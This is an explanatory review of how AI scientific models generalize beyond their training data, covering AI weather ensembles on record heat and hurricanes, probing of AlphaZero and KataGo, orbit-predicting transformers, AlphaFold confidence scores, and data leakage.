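Tropical cyclones show a similar difference between variables. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI ensembles with the European ensemble on storms that had reached hurricane strength, scoring each by how much probability it gave to the storm's observed position. FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, outperformed the European ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, and GenCast outperformed it on 78%. On 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 outperformed it on 68%.

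Both AI models in the 2025 test underestimated the strongest winds by similar amounts in forecasts for the first several days, while the European ensemble's bias stayed below 10%. The choice of storms cannot easily explain this difference, because every model was tested on the same ones. ERA5 may be part of the cause, because it understates cyclone winds and the AI models' storms resembled those in ERA5 even after extra training on the operational analysis, which has stronger storms.

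The AI ensembles' spread was also poorly calibrated around these storms, so their probabilities of extreme wind may be unreliable. They did reproduce the tendency for lower pressure to accompany stronger wind, with a rank correlation of about −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. The models had trained on many cyclones, and the researchers did not select storms stronger than any in the training data. The results therefore show how well the models forecast known kinds of storm, unlike tests that remove strong cyclones from the training data.

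### Two versions of the same weather

Reference data is also a problem for the ensemble studies. By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818. Only 317,268 appeared in both, although many of the others were close together in place and time. Some of the disagreement comes from mountains and coasts, which the operational analysis represents in finer detail.

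When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage. They still did better on heat records three and a half days ahead, but the European ensemble had the better Brier score at three days. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite pattern for models trained on ERA5, which lost ground when scored against the operational analysis. In that comparison, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini generally fell behind the European ensemble at the record threshold for heat, though most regained the lead on records broken by a wider margin.

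Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own past records. At three days, the Brier score for records was 10% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 7% lower for WeatherGen than for the European ensemble. At three and a half days, the scores were 19% and 16% lower. This check is not fully independent because both gridded references use station data, but no AI model in the test had trained directly on these measurements.

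The AI ensembles also look worse when checked against the stations. About half the station records were hotter than any AI member predicted, compared with 62–63% for the European ensemble. Some of these misses probably arise because a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot match the temperature at one thermometer.

### Local records and the training data

The main ensemble results for records come from 2022 alone, and both studies are preprints. One heatwave can set records in thousands of grid cells, so there are far fewer independent tests than records. Another year with different heatwaves could change the size of the AI models' lead, especially in particular regions.

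A record-breaking value can also fall within the range of a model's training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records using data from 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 used for 2022 had trained on data through 2021. Some of the records may therefore have been cooler than temperatures in its training data for the same place. GraphCast's main 2020 forecasts in the April study have the same problem to a lesser degree, because that version had trained on data through 2019.

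Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. The training data for their other three AI ensembles ended in 2018 or 2019, so the success of those ensembles is better evidence that AI models can forecast heat beyond the local record.

Even then, similar weather may have occurred elsewhere. Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but such temperatures are common in many other countries, and a global model learns from all of them. The models may have relied on translocation, as GraphCast seems to have done for Dubai's rainfall. If so, their success is compatible with FourCastNet's failure after researchers removed strong cyclones in every ocean from its training data. Models that forecast a local record could therefore still fail on heat that is unprecedented worldwide.

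*Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and Sebastian Engelke suspect AI ensembles have limits of this kind and are now testing them. Wessel and colleagues agree that their results do not rule out such limits, and suggest more experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the models. For heat, researchers would remove the most extreme heatwaves everywhere, so that a model could not learn about them from another region.

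## Whether these systems have learned the concepts people use

A weather model that has learned why air heats up might predict temperatures higher than any in its training data, while one that has learned only which weather maps come before hot days might not, though both could score equally well on ordinary days. Similarly, KataGo plays better than any professional but misjudges a ring of stones that a beginner can judge correctly. It may lack the beginner's concept of a safe group and rely on another feature that predicts safety just as well in the positions it trained on.

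### How a shortcut passes for a concept

Shortcut learning happens when a system learns a feature that gives the right answers on its training data but isn't what the task is about. Suppose a program learns to count the houses on a street, and every street in its training data has two ends. It could learn to count each house once, or it could learn to start at one end, walk from house to house adding one each time, and stop when there is no next house. Both rules give the right count on every training street. On a circular road with 12 houses, the walking rule never reaches an end, so if the program stops after 100 steps, it reports 100 houses.

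Training can't favour the better rule, because it only compares answers on the training streets. Which rule the program learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some rules over others when several fit the data. Adding a few circular roads to the training data may not help much, because if they make up one street in 10,000, the walking rule is still right on 99.99% of streets.

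KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposes an explanation for the ring error that is very close to this example, with liberties instead of houses. The altered binding-site test also fits, since models that still placed ATP in a ruined pocket may have learned that related proteins bind it there. No one has identified the rule inside the network in either case.

A system may also play well without having learned the relevant concept. At one stage of training, the adversary that attacked KataGo was winning more games against later versions of the program but fewer against an early, weaker one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version was no better at recognising the danger. It made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

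### Reading a concept from a network

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe tests whether a particular concept can be read from them. Researchers choose a concept that they can calculate for any input, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They record the activations z for many positions and fit a simple predictor,

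g(z) = w · z + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They then test it on new positions. The predictor has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the concept for itself from activations that merely describe the board. For a concept with a numerical value, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's true value in each test position and c̄ is its average. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

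McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used positions from human games to test whether chess concepts could be predicted from the internal activations of a network that had learned entirely from self-play. They took concepts from the hand-written evaluation rules of Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own. As controls, they fitted the same kind of predictor to the raw board and to random numbers.

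Probes predicted many human concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed something relevant to them. By the tenth of the network's 20 main layers, probes could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to predict, and a few were almost impossible. A second training run gave similar results.

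Some of the probe's largest errors reflected a real difference between Stockfish and AlphaZero. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe predicted a score much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish handles exchanges of pieces in its search, so its evaluation rules don't need to account for an imminent capture. AlphaZero's network apparently does account for it.

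### What a probe does not prove

A high probe score shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have detected a feature that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that testing on new positions does not rule this out, because that feature will usually be present there too. In the street example, a probe could read the number of houses perfectly from a program that used the walking rule, as long as every test street had two ends. Probes tested on ordinary inputs can therefore miss the shortcuts that make a system brittle.

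A low score is ambiguous as well. The network may store the concept in a form that a simple predictor cannot read.

Changing the activations and watching what the network does is a better test of whether it uses a concept. Researchers could instead change the position, but that often changes several concepts at once. For example, if moving a queen would expose its own king to check, researchers can't change whether the queen is open to capture without changing other facts about the position. Altering the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

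### KataGo's activations on rings

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations without training a probe. They used their pairs of near-identical positions, in which one position has a closed ring and the other a broken ring. They built one pair by hand, took another from a game between a person and KataGo, and adapted a third from one of the adversary's games. They also made a control pair in which the ring was broken in both positions.

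Each main layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26 of roughly 40, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring closed but did not change in the control pair. These channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on hand-made ring positions, which suggests that this training changed how the network handles rings.

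KataGo's judgement changed with the ring even though the correct answer stayed the same. This is better evidence of a missing concept than a low probe score would be. The result does not show where the error starts, because layer 26 may only pass on a mistake from an earlier layer, as Wang and colleagues note. They also did not alter the channels to test whether KataGo's judgement improved.

The researchers also built a position without a ring that Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two groups. A person who understands the rule has no trouble with the position, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The position is unlike anything in a real game, and the researchers think it is hard because a single mistake in a long series of moves loses the game.

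### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A network might also have useful concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero. They started with positions in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves, then tried to find activation patterns linked to the plans AlphaZero chose after search.

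Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first rejected the 97.6% that could not be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero through example positions. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them too well. The researchers also checked their method on known chess themes. Pushing AlphaZero's activations towards a theme helped it solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these patterns affect its moves.

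Four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then took a test. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study does not report which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
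|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But this is limited evidence that they learned particular concepts. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The players may have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. A control group that studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions would have helped to distinguish this from learning the concepts.

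The players' comments suggest that they learned something about AlphaZero's plans. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakens the position around the enemy king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. A grandmaster who had chosen a more natural bishop move recognised the purpose of AlphaZero's move after seeing the analysis. That player's score on puzzles about the same concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four on a new set.

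### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Physics is useful for testing whether a model has learned a concept because researchers already know the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict a planet's next positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on the planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance from the sun. The model's predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

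The training task may not have required Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed an ellipse. A model could predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to its earlier positions, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Within this training data, that method works as well as applying Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it tests how a model behaves after learning a new task from a small dataset. The researchers create many such datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board. For yes-or-no answers, they measure

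R = probability of the same answer for two inputs with the same state

D = probability of different answers for two inputs with different states

A model that always answers yes scores 1 on R and 0 on D, so a model needs to do well on both. In the board game Othello, the models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next instead of by where the pieces were, which is another likely shortcut because they had been trained to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues also found that models with better scores did better on new tasks that depended on the state.

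*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of its design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random code for each, so at first neighbouring positions looked no more alike than distant ones. After training, a probe of the codes recovered the coordinates with an r² of about 0.86, which was too imprecise to preserve the shape of an orbit. Without accurate distances, the model couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

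They made three changes. Their model used continuous coordinates, trained with some noise in the earlier positions, and based each prediction on only the most recent ones. The last change matters because Newton's laws give the next position approximately from the two before it:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt is the time between observations, and GM sets the strength of the sun's gravity. Liu and colleagues report that a model with a long history learned to fit ellipses, while one with a short history developed internal representations of force.

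A transformer can learn something like Newton's law, at least on simplified orbits. But the researchers gave it a strong hint by removing the history it would have needed to fit an ellipse, which they knew to do because they knew the law. Finding force in the activations also doesn't show that the model would pass Vafa and colleagues' test, which measures whether a model uses force when it learns a new task.

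### Weather models that can predict the past

FourCastNet could forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well without reproducing gradient-wind balance. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at two more basic physical properties of the atmosphere in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*.

One concept people use in weather forecasting is the butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, very small errors in the starting conditions grow especially fast, because they begin among small, rapid motions and spread to larger ones. More precise measurements therefore improve forecasts less and less, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In the AI models, small errors grew at a rate that did not depend on their size.

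The other property is the direction of time. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and a calculation run backwards has to undo that smoothing, so tiny errors grow rapidly. The researchers trained AI models to predict backwards by swapping the inputs and outputs. On ERA5, their model made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both results to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, behaved like the weather models. Networks of the same design trained on all the variables, at short intervals, showed rapid error growth, and their predictions of the past blew up, as they should given the physics. But their errors in forecasting the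 slow variables were about seven times as large as those of the first networks.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Forecasts from the version that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps had more realistic error growth, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds error. In Lorenz 96, however, short steps did not produce realistic error growth when the fast variables were missing.

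The researchers think AI weather models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the errors that small motions cause. If so, the models forecast ordinary weather so well partly because they are missing some of the physics.

### Does a reliable system need human concepts?

One view is that failures outside the training data show that a system has not learned the human concept, because a concept such as force applies far beyond the examples from which people learned it. This argument is strongest when the concept is part of the task. For example, the rules of Go remove any group without liberties, whatever its shape, so a program that judges ring-shaped groups by a different standard is wrong.

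Giving a system a concept may not be enough to make it reliable. KataGo receives the number of liberties as an input and is trained to predict who will own each point on the board, yet it still misjudges rings of stones. A reliable system would also have to use the concept in unfamiliar positions.

Another view is that human concepts are only one way to compress what matters about a problem, and that a machine's may work better. Chess players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre, developing their pieces and protecting their king. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero plays more flexibly because it did not learn these rules from people. The weather results also show that a more physically realistic model can forecast less accurately. But neither study shows that machine concepts generalize better to unfamiliar inputs. The grandmaster study used AlphaZero's own moves as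 the correct answers, and the weather study measured accuracy mainly in ordinary conditions.

People also have blind spots. One of the world's best chess players solved none of the first 12 AlphaZero puzzles, so human concepts do not guarantee good judgement. But people may correct a mistake more easily than these systems once someone points it out. The grandmasters improved after 12 to 16 worked examples, whereas KataGo trained on many ring positions and still lost to new variations. The comparison is uneven, because nobody designed the grandmasters' second set of puzzles to defeat what they had just learned.

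### Experiments that would help

In Go, researchers could test whether the channels that react to rings cause KataGo's error by altering them and checking whether it then judges the groups correctly. To test whether human concepts improve reliability more generally, they could train two programs to the same strength, penalising one whenever its judgement of a group changed for a reason irrelevant under the rules. They would then train new adversaries against both. If the concept matters, the penalised program should be harder to beat, including by attacks that do not involve rings. If it is only one useful description among several, the two programs should be about equally vulnerable, perhaps in different positions.

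A fair comparison would test people and the program on the same unfamiliar positions, chosen because a familiar rule of thumb fails there. Both would then see the same number of corrected examples before a second test. The correct answers would have to come from the rules or from exhaustive analysis, because treating either side's preferred move as correct would decide the result in advance.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether AI weather models struggle with unprecedented extremes partly because small-scale physics is missing. Researchers could test this by training matching models on finer and coarser data, leaving the strongest storms out of both datasets, and testing the models on those storms. If the model trained on finer data forecast ordinary weather worse but the omitted storms better, the missing physics would probably be part of the reason.

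## Built-in confidence scores as warnings

Users usually can't tell in advance which shortcuts a network has learned, so they often rely on its confidence scores to warn them of unreliable outputs. KataGo's estimated chance of winning gave almost no warning of the cyclic attack. AlphaFold's scores are better warnings for some kinds of unfamiliar input but not for others.

### Calibration and ranking

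Calibration, the match between a score's confidence and the share of outputs that are right, can be written as

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

Ranking is a separate property. A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. The usual measure is AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

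A score can be well calibrated but rank predictions poorly, or the reverse. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. A forecaster who gives 2% before every wet day and 1% before every dry day has an AUC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Good ranking is enough for deciding which of ten predictions to test first, but relying on a prediction without testing it also requires calibration.

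Calibration also depends on the inputs, as WeatherNext 2's results for record heat and extreme wind showed.

Developers usually train a confidence score on the same kind of data as the predictions. Let z stand for everything about an input that the scoring part of the network can detect. Training pushes the score towards

c(z) = average accuracy on training examples with the same z

Suppose 1,000 training proteins share one value of z and the network predicts 950 of them correctly. Proteins with that value will get a score of about 95%, which stays accurate even if they are more or less common in the user's data than in the training data. But suppose half of the user's proteins carry a mutation that destroys their structure and hardly changes z. The score is still about 95%, although fewer than half of the predictions are right. A score can therefore stay accurate when the mix of familiar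 inputs changes, yet be wrong when new inputs resemble familiar ones but have different correct answers.

### How AlphaFold scores its own predictions

AlphaFold's pLDDT is an estimate of LDDT, the local distance difference test, which compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. For each residue, it takes the distances to nearby atoms in the experimental structure and finds the share, s, that the prediction reproduces to within a given tolerance. The score is the average over four tolerances:

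LDDT = ¼ · [s(0.5 Å) + s(1 Å) + s(2 Å) + s(4 Å)]

If a prediction reproduces 50% of a residue's distances to within 0.5 Å, 70% to within 1 Å, 90% to within 2 Å and all of them to within 4 Å, the residue scores 77.5 out of 100.

*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains that AlphaFold 2 describes each residue with 384 numbers. During training, a separate part of the network learns to predict from those numbers the score the residue would get when compared with a crystal structure. A user has no crystal structure, so they rely on the network's estimate instead of the real score.

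Because LDDT uses only nearby distances, it can miss errors on a larger scale. AlphaFold may predict two compact parts of a protein, called domains, almost perfectly but set them at the wrong angle to each other. Predicted aligned error (PAE) can reveal this. For residues i and j, it is the expected error in the position of j, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are aligned at i. The network learns to predict this from its errors on training structures. Low values between two domains mean that their relative position is probably right, and high values mean that it may be arbitrary. According to *Advances and opportunities for computational interrogation of plant proteins* (2026), pTM rates the overall fold and ipTM rates how the chains in a complex fit together. Both are summary scores from 0 to 1.

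### How often confident predictions are wrong

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with crystal structures from the six months starting in December 2021. The last row of the table compares structures of the same protein in two crystal forms.

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
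| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors grow steadily as pLDDT falls, so the score ranks residues well. A pLDDT of 90 estimates local accuracy, not a 90% chance of being right, so the 10% in the first row does not show that the score is miscalibrated. In DeepMind's own tests, pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high, and its correlation with the real LDDT was 0.76.

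Some of the error is also large-scale distortion, which pLDDT does not measure. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction to fit the experimental structure, the median difference fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. The same treatment reduced the difference between pairs of crystal forms only from 0.6 to 0.4 Å, so distortion accounted for much of AlphaFold's extra error.

Fine details were less reliable. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed clearly from the published structure, compared with 6% between crystal forms of the same protein. At least 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. The rate was similar (53 of 733) for residues that the original papers had discussed, often for their role in the protein's function. A high score is therefore weak support for conclusions about exactly how a protein binds another molecule.

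The sample was also easier than a typical set of human proteins. In the sample, 86% of residues scored above 90, compared with 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. Only about 2% of the sample's residues scored below 70, so the figures for that group are imprecise.

### Low confidence as a sign of disorder

Low pLDDT is most useful as a marker of disordered regions. *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* (2025) cites an analysis of all human proteins that linked lower scores to disorder. Sarti and Cazals cite a benchmark in which AlphaFold 2 detected disorder better than IUPred2, a program designed for that task.

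Besides disorder, an alignment with too few related sequences can lower the score, according to *Proteo-genomics-guided interpretation of somatic mutations in cancer genomes* (2026). Across 49 species, 30–40% of residues score below 70, and many of them lie deep inside a protein or among high-scoring neighbours, where disorder is less likely.

Some low-scoring predictions are mostly correct. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) identified 551 human predictions in which at least 30 low-scoring residues in a row looked like normal folded protein. Only 35 had an experimental structure covering enough of those residues for a comparison, but some of these matched well. Discarding everything that scores below 70 would therefore throw away some good structures.

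The more dangerous mistake is a confident helix in a disordered region. Sarti and Cazals found that standard quality checks did not single out these false helices. PROCHECK and PhiSiCal-Checkup check local angles, which are usually normal in a false helix, so they mostly flagged the loose strands that AlphaFold produces for real disorder. VoroMQA, which checks how tightly atoms pack, gave poor scores to both false helices and loose strands.

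### Fold switchers and mutants

For fold-switching proteins, choosing the most confident models made the results worse. About 30% of models from AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups, matched neither known fold. Chakravarty and colleagues found that this share rose to nearly 70% among its highest-ranked models. AF-cluster had found the second fold of 18 proteins, but only 7 of those folds remained among the high-confidence models. This may be partly because AF-cluster uses small alignments, which tend to lower pLDDT even when the structure is right.

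The researchers also used AlphaFold 2 to score both experimental structures of each protein. The more stable fold got the better score 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same method had picked good structures out of varied models for 283 ordinary proteins, but that success did not carry over to these proteins with two folds.

Pak and colleagues found that pLDDT fell at the mutated residue in 87% of destabilizing point mutations, but the size of the fall was unrelated to how much stability the protein lost. The normal protein's pLDDT is more useful, because where it is below 50, programs that estimate the effects of mutations from AlphaFold's structures agree less with experiments, according to *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*.

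Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested much larger changes on 200 proteins. They replaced residues with very different ones, mostly near the middle of the sequence, where residues are more likely to be buried. AlphaFold 3's ranking score, its overall confidence in a structure, averaged 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced. Users commonly treat 0.6 as the threshold for high confidence, and the average fell below it only when 40% of residues were replaced. Deleting residues lowered the average more, to 0.60 at 5% and 0.48 at 10%.

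No laboratory made these mutants, and Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold's own prediction for the normal protein. The test therefore does not prove that the confident structures are wrong, although many of these proteins would probably not fold. A natural relative that differs at 20% of its residues usually has the same fold, so it is reasonable for a score based on natural proteins to stay high. BCCIPα is a natural exception, since it matches about 80% of BCCIPβ but folds differently.

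Confidence can also stay high when the prediction changes. Sarti and Cazals cite work in which altering five residues led AlphaFold 2 to predict drastically different structures, often with about the same confidence as before.

### Unfamiliar ligands

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether ipTM could separate right from wrong ligand poses. They chose the best cut-off for each co-folding model, from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, so a pose scoring 0.9 would count as right with Chai-1 but wrong with Protenix. They then sampled equal numbers of right and wrong poses at each level of similarity to the training data. Boltz-1's score classified 70–90% of them correctly, and the other models' scores classified fewer than 75% correctly. Accuracy did not fall for complexes unlike the training data.

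Even if confidence scores rank poses equally well for familiar and unfamiliar ligands, a given score may not be equally trustworthy for both, because the share of poses that are right can differ. Suppose a cut-off accepts 75% of right poses and 25% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 poses are right, it accepts 60 right and 5 wrong, so 92% of the accepted poses are right. If only 20 are right, it accepts 15 right and 20 wrong, so only 43% of the accepted poses are right.

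*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* found similar ranking ability on a single protein. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT for the ligand had an AUC of 0.76 for separating right from wrong poses. The researchers then tried it on a different question, whether a molecule binds at all, using compounds that laboratories had tested against three other proteins:

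| Protein | Compounds | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 0.46 | About 0.71 | About 0.71 |

The figures are AUCs for separating binders from non-binders. The comparison favours docking somewhat, because docking had selected the compounds, but AlphaFold 3's results are poor even on their own. Its score estimates how accurately it has placed a ligand, and experimental structures of complexes contain only ligands that bind, so nothing directly makes the score fall for a molecule that doesn't bind. Similarly, AlphaFold 3 often kept ligands in the pockets that Masters and colleagues had altered to prevent binding.

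### When models agree and are wrong together

Another possible warning is disagreement between separately trained models. If several models make predictions f for a quantity whose true value is y, and f̄ is the average prediction, then

average of (f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f − f̄)²

The left side is the models' average squared error. A user who does not know y can calculate only the last term, the disagreement. Suppose three models forecast central pressures of 982, 984 and 986 hPa for a hurricane that reaches 960 hPa. The average squared error is about 579, of which the disagreement contributes less than 3.

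Separate training runs usually use different random starting values and a different order of examples, so the resulting models may disagree where the data leave several answers open. They tend to agree where the same gap or bias in the data pushes them all towards the same wrong answer. For example, the five FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones agreed on a wrong forecast for Hurricane Lee.

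Models from different developers can also share errors. In the Mac1 tests, the size of AlphaFold 3's errors had a correlation of 0.72 with the size of Chai-1's, 0.52 with Boltz-2's, and 0.45 with those of the docking program DOCK3.7. For one compound, AVI-4225, all four methods gave the wrong pose, although AlphaFold 3's ligand pLDDT was 86 and Chai-1's ipTM was 0.91. Part of the molecule resembles a familiar chemical group and was probably placed correctly, which may explain the high scores.

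Despite these correlations, comparing AlphaFold 3 with another model would have revealed some of its large errors, because the two models were badly wrong in different ways. In other cases, the second model made a similar error, and the comparison would have given false reassurance. Docking is a more independent check, but it placed only 40% of the Mac1 ligands correctly, compared with roughly 70% for AlphaFold 3, so many disagreements between the two methods would be false alarms.

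### Distance from the training data

A user can also measure how similar an input is to anything in the training data. For ligands, the similarity score used in Runs N' Poses predicts accuracy well. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1, so more of the test complexes were similar to its training data, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement in accuracy at a given level of similarity.

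The co-folding models' trouble with unfamiliar complexes seems to reflect a weakness of the models and not just harder complexes. A physics-based docking program given the correct shape of each protein did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data. But docking into AlphaFold 3's predicted pockets got worse as similarity fell, so switching to docking helps less if the user has no experimental structure of the protein.

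The choice of similarity measure matters. Complexes with similarity scores of only 30–40 shared, on average, more than 60% of their protein sequence with the closest training example, so a user who compared only sequences would have considered them familiar. In the Mac1 tests, the ligand's chemical similarity to earlier Mac1 ligands hardly predicted AlphaFold 3's error, probably because the archive already held many structures of that pocket.

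Users can't compute the Runs N' Poses score for a new prediction, because it compares the ligand's true pose, which they don't yet know, with poses in the training data. Using the predicted pose instead could make a memorized mistake look safe because it resembles those training poses.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a guaranteed bound. Suppose a laboratory has 99 proteins with known structures. It runs the predictor on each, sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest as its bound. If the next protein is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. There is then at least a 90% chance that it falls within the bound. In general, for n known cases and an accepted failure rate α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where

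k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, because a poor model gets a wide bound. But it is an average over all inputs, so it can hold overall while failing on a rare kind of input. It also no longer applies if new inputs come from a different distribution, because they are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, about 87% of residues were within 2 Å of the experimental position. That share would fall below 60% if the mix of pLDDT scores matched that of all human proteins and the error rate for each score range stayed the same. Many of the extra failures would be in disordered regions that have no single correct position, but a bound of 2 Å would still be badly wrong there.

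Setting a separate bound for each range of pLDDT would fix this problem, because only the mix of scores has changed. It would not help with a mutation that destroys the fold and leaves pLDDT at 92. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for some other shifts if the user knows how much more common each kind of input has become, but it can't supply a bound for a kind of input missing from the known cases.

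### What to check besides the score

| Input | What AlphaFold's scores show | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered region | Usually low pLDDT, sometimes a confident false helix | Number of related sequences, and a separate disorder predictor |
| Several domains | Wrong placement can go with high pLDDT | PAE between the domains |
| Protein with two folds | No reliable sign of the second fold | Laboratory evidence of a second structure |
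| Point mutation | Little change in pLDDT | A stability measurement, or a program that estimates stability |
| Unfamiliar ligand | A moderately good ranking of poses | The closest known complexes, docking and, for important cases, a crystal structure |
| Molecule that may not bind | Little or no warning | A binding measurement |

Checks for physically impossible structures are quick and worth running on any ligand pose. In Škrinjar and colleagues' tests, 23% of predictions had ligand atoms too close to the protein, and 16% had the ligand's atoms in a mirror-image arrangement. But correct poses passed such checks about as often for unfamiliar complexes as for familiar ones, so passing doesn't show that a complex is familiar.

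A user with access to suitable experimental results can also test the score directly, using cases that are of the same kind as the intended ones but were not in the model's training data. A few cases can expose a serious problem but can't rule one out. If 20 confident predictions are all right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

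## Blind challenges as tests of generalization

Testing a predictor on past cases can make it look more reliable than it is. Its training data may include close relatives of those cases, and its developers may already have seen the answers. In a blind challenge, entrants submit predictions before they know the answers, but the training data may still include close relatives of the test cases.

### Leaks between training and test data

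Data leakage happens when information about the test answers reaches a model or its developers before the test. Near-duplicates are one cause. If a laboratory makes 50 versions of a molecule and a developer puts a random fifth of all molecules in the test set, about ten of the versions land there, and the model can do well on them by copying the answers for the 40 in the training set. If 60% of the test molecules have near-duplicates in the training set, and the model gets 95% of those right and 50% of the rest, it scores 77%, but a chemist using it on a new family of molecules would get 50% accuracy.

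Developers can reduce this problem by grouping similar molecules and keeping each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Mol-JEPA* (2026) does this with Tanimoto similarity, which compares lists of the chemical fragments in two molecules:

T = fragments in both molecules / fragments in either molecule

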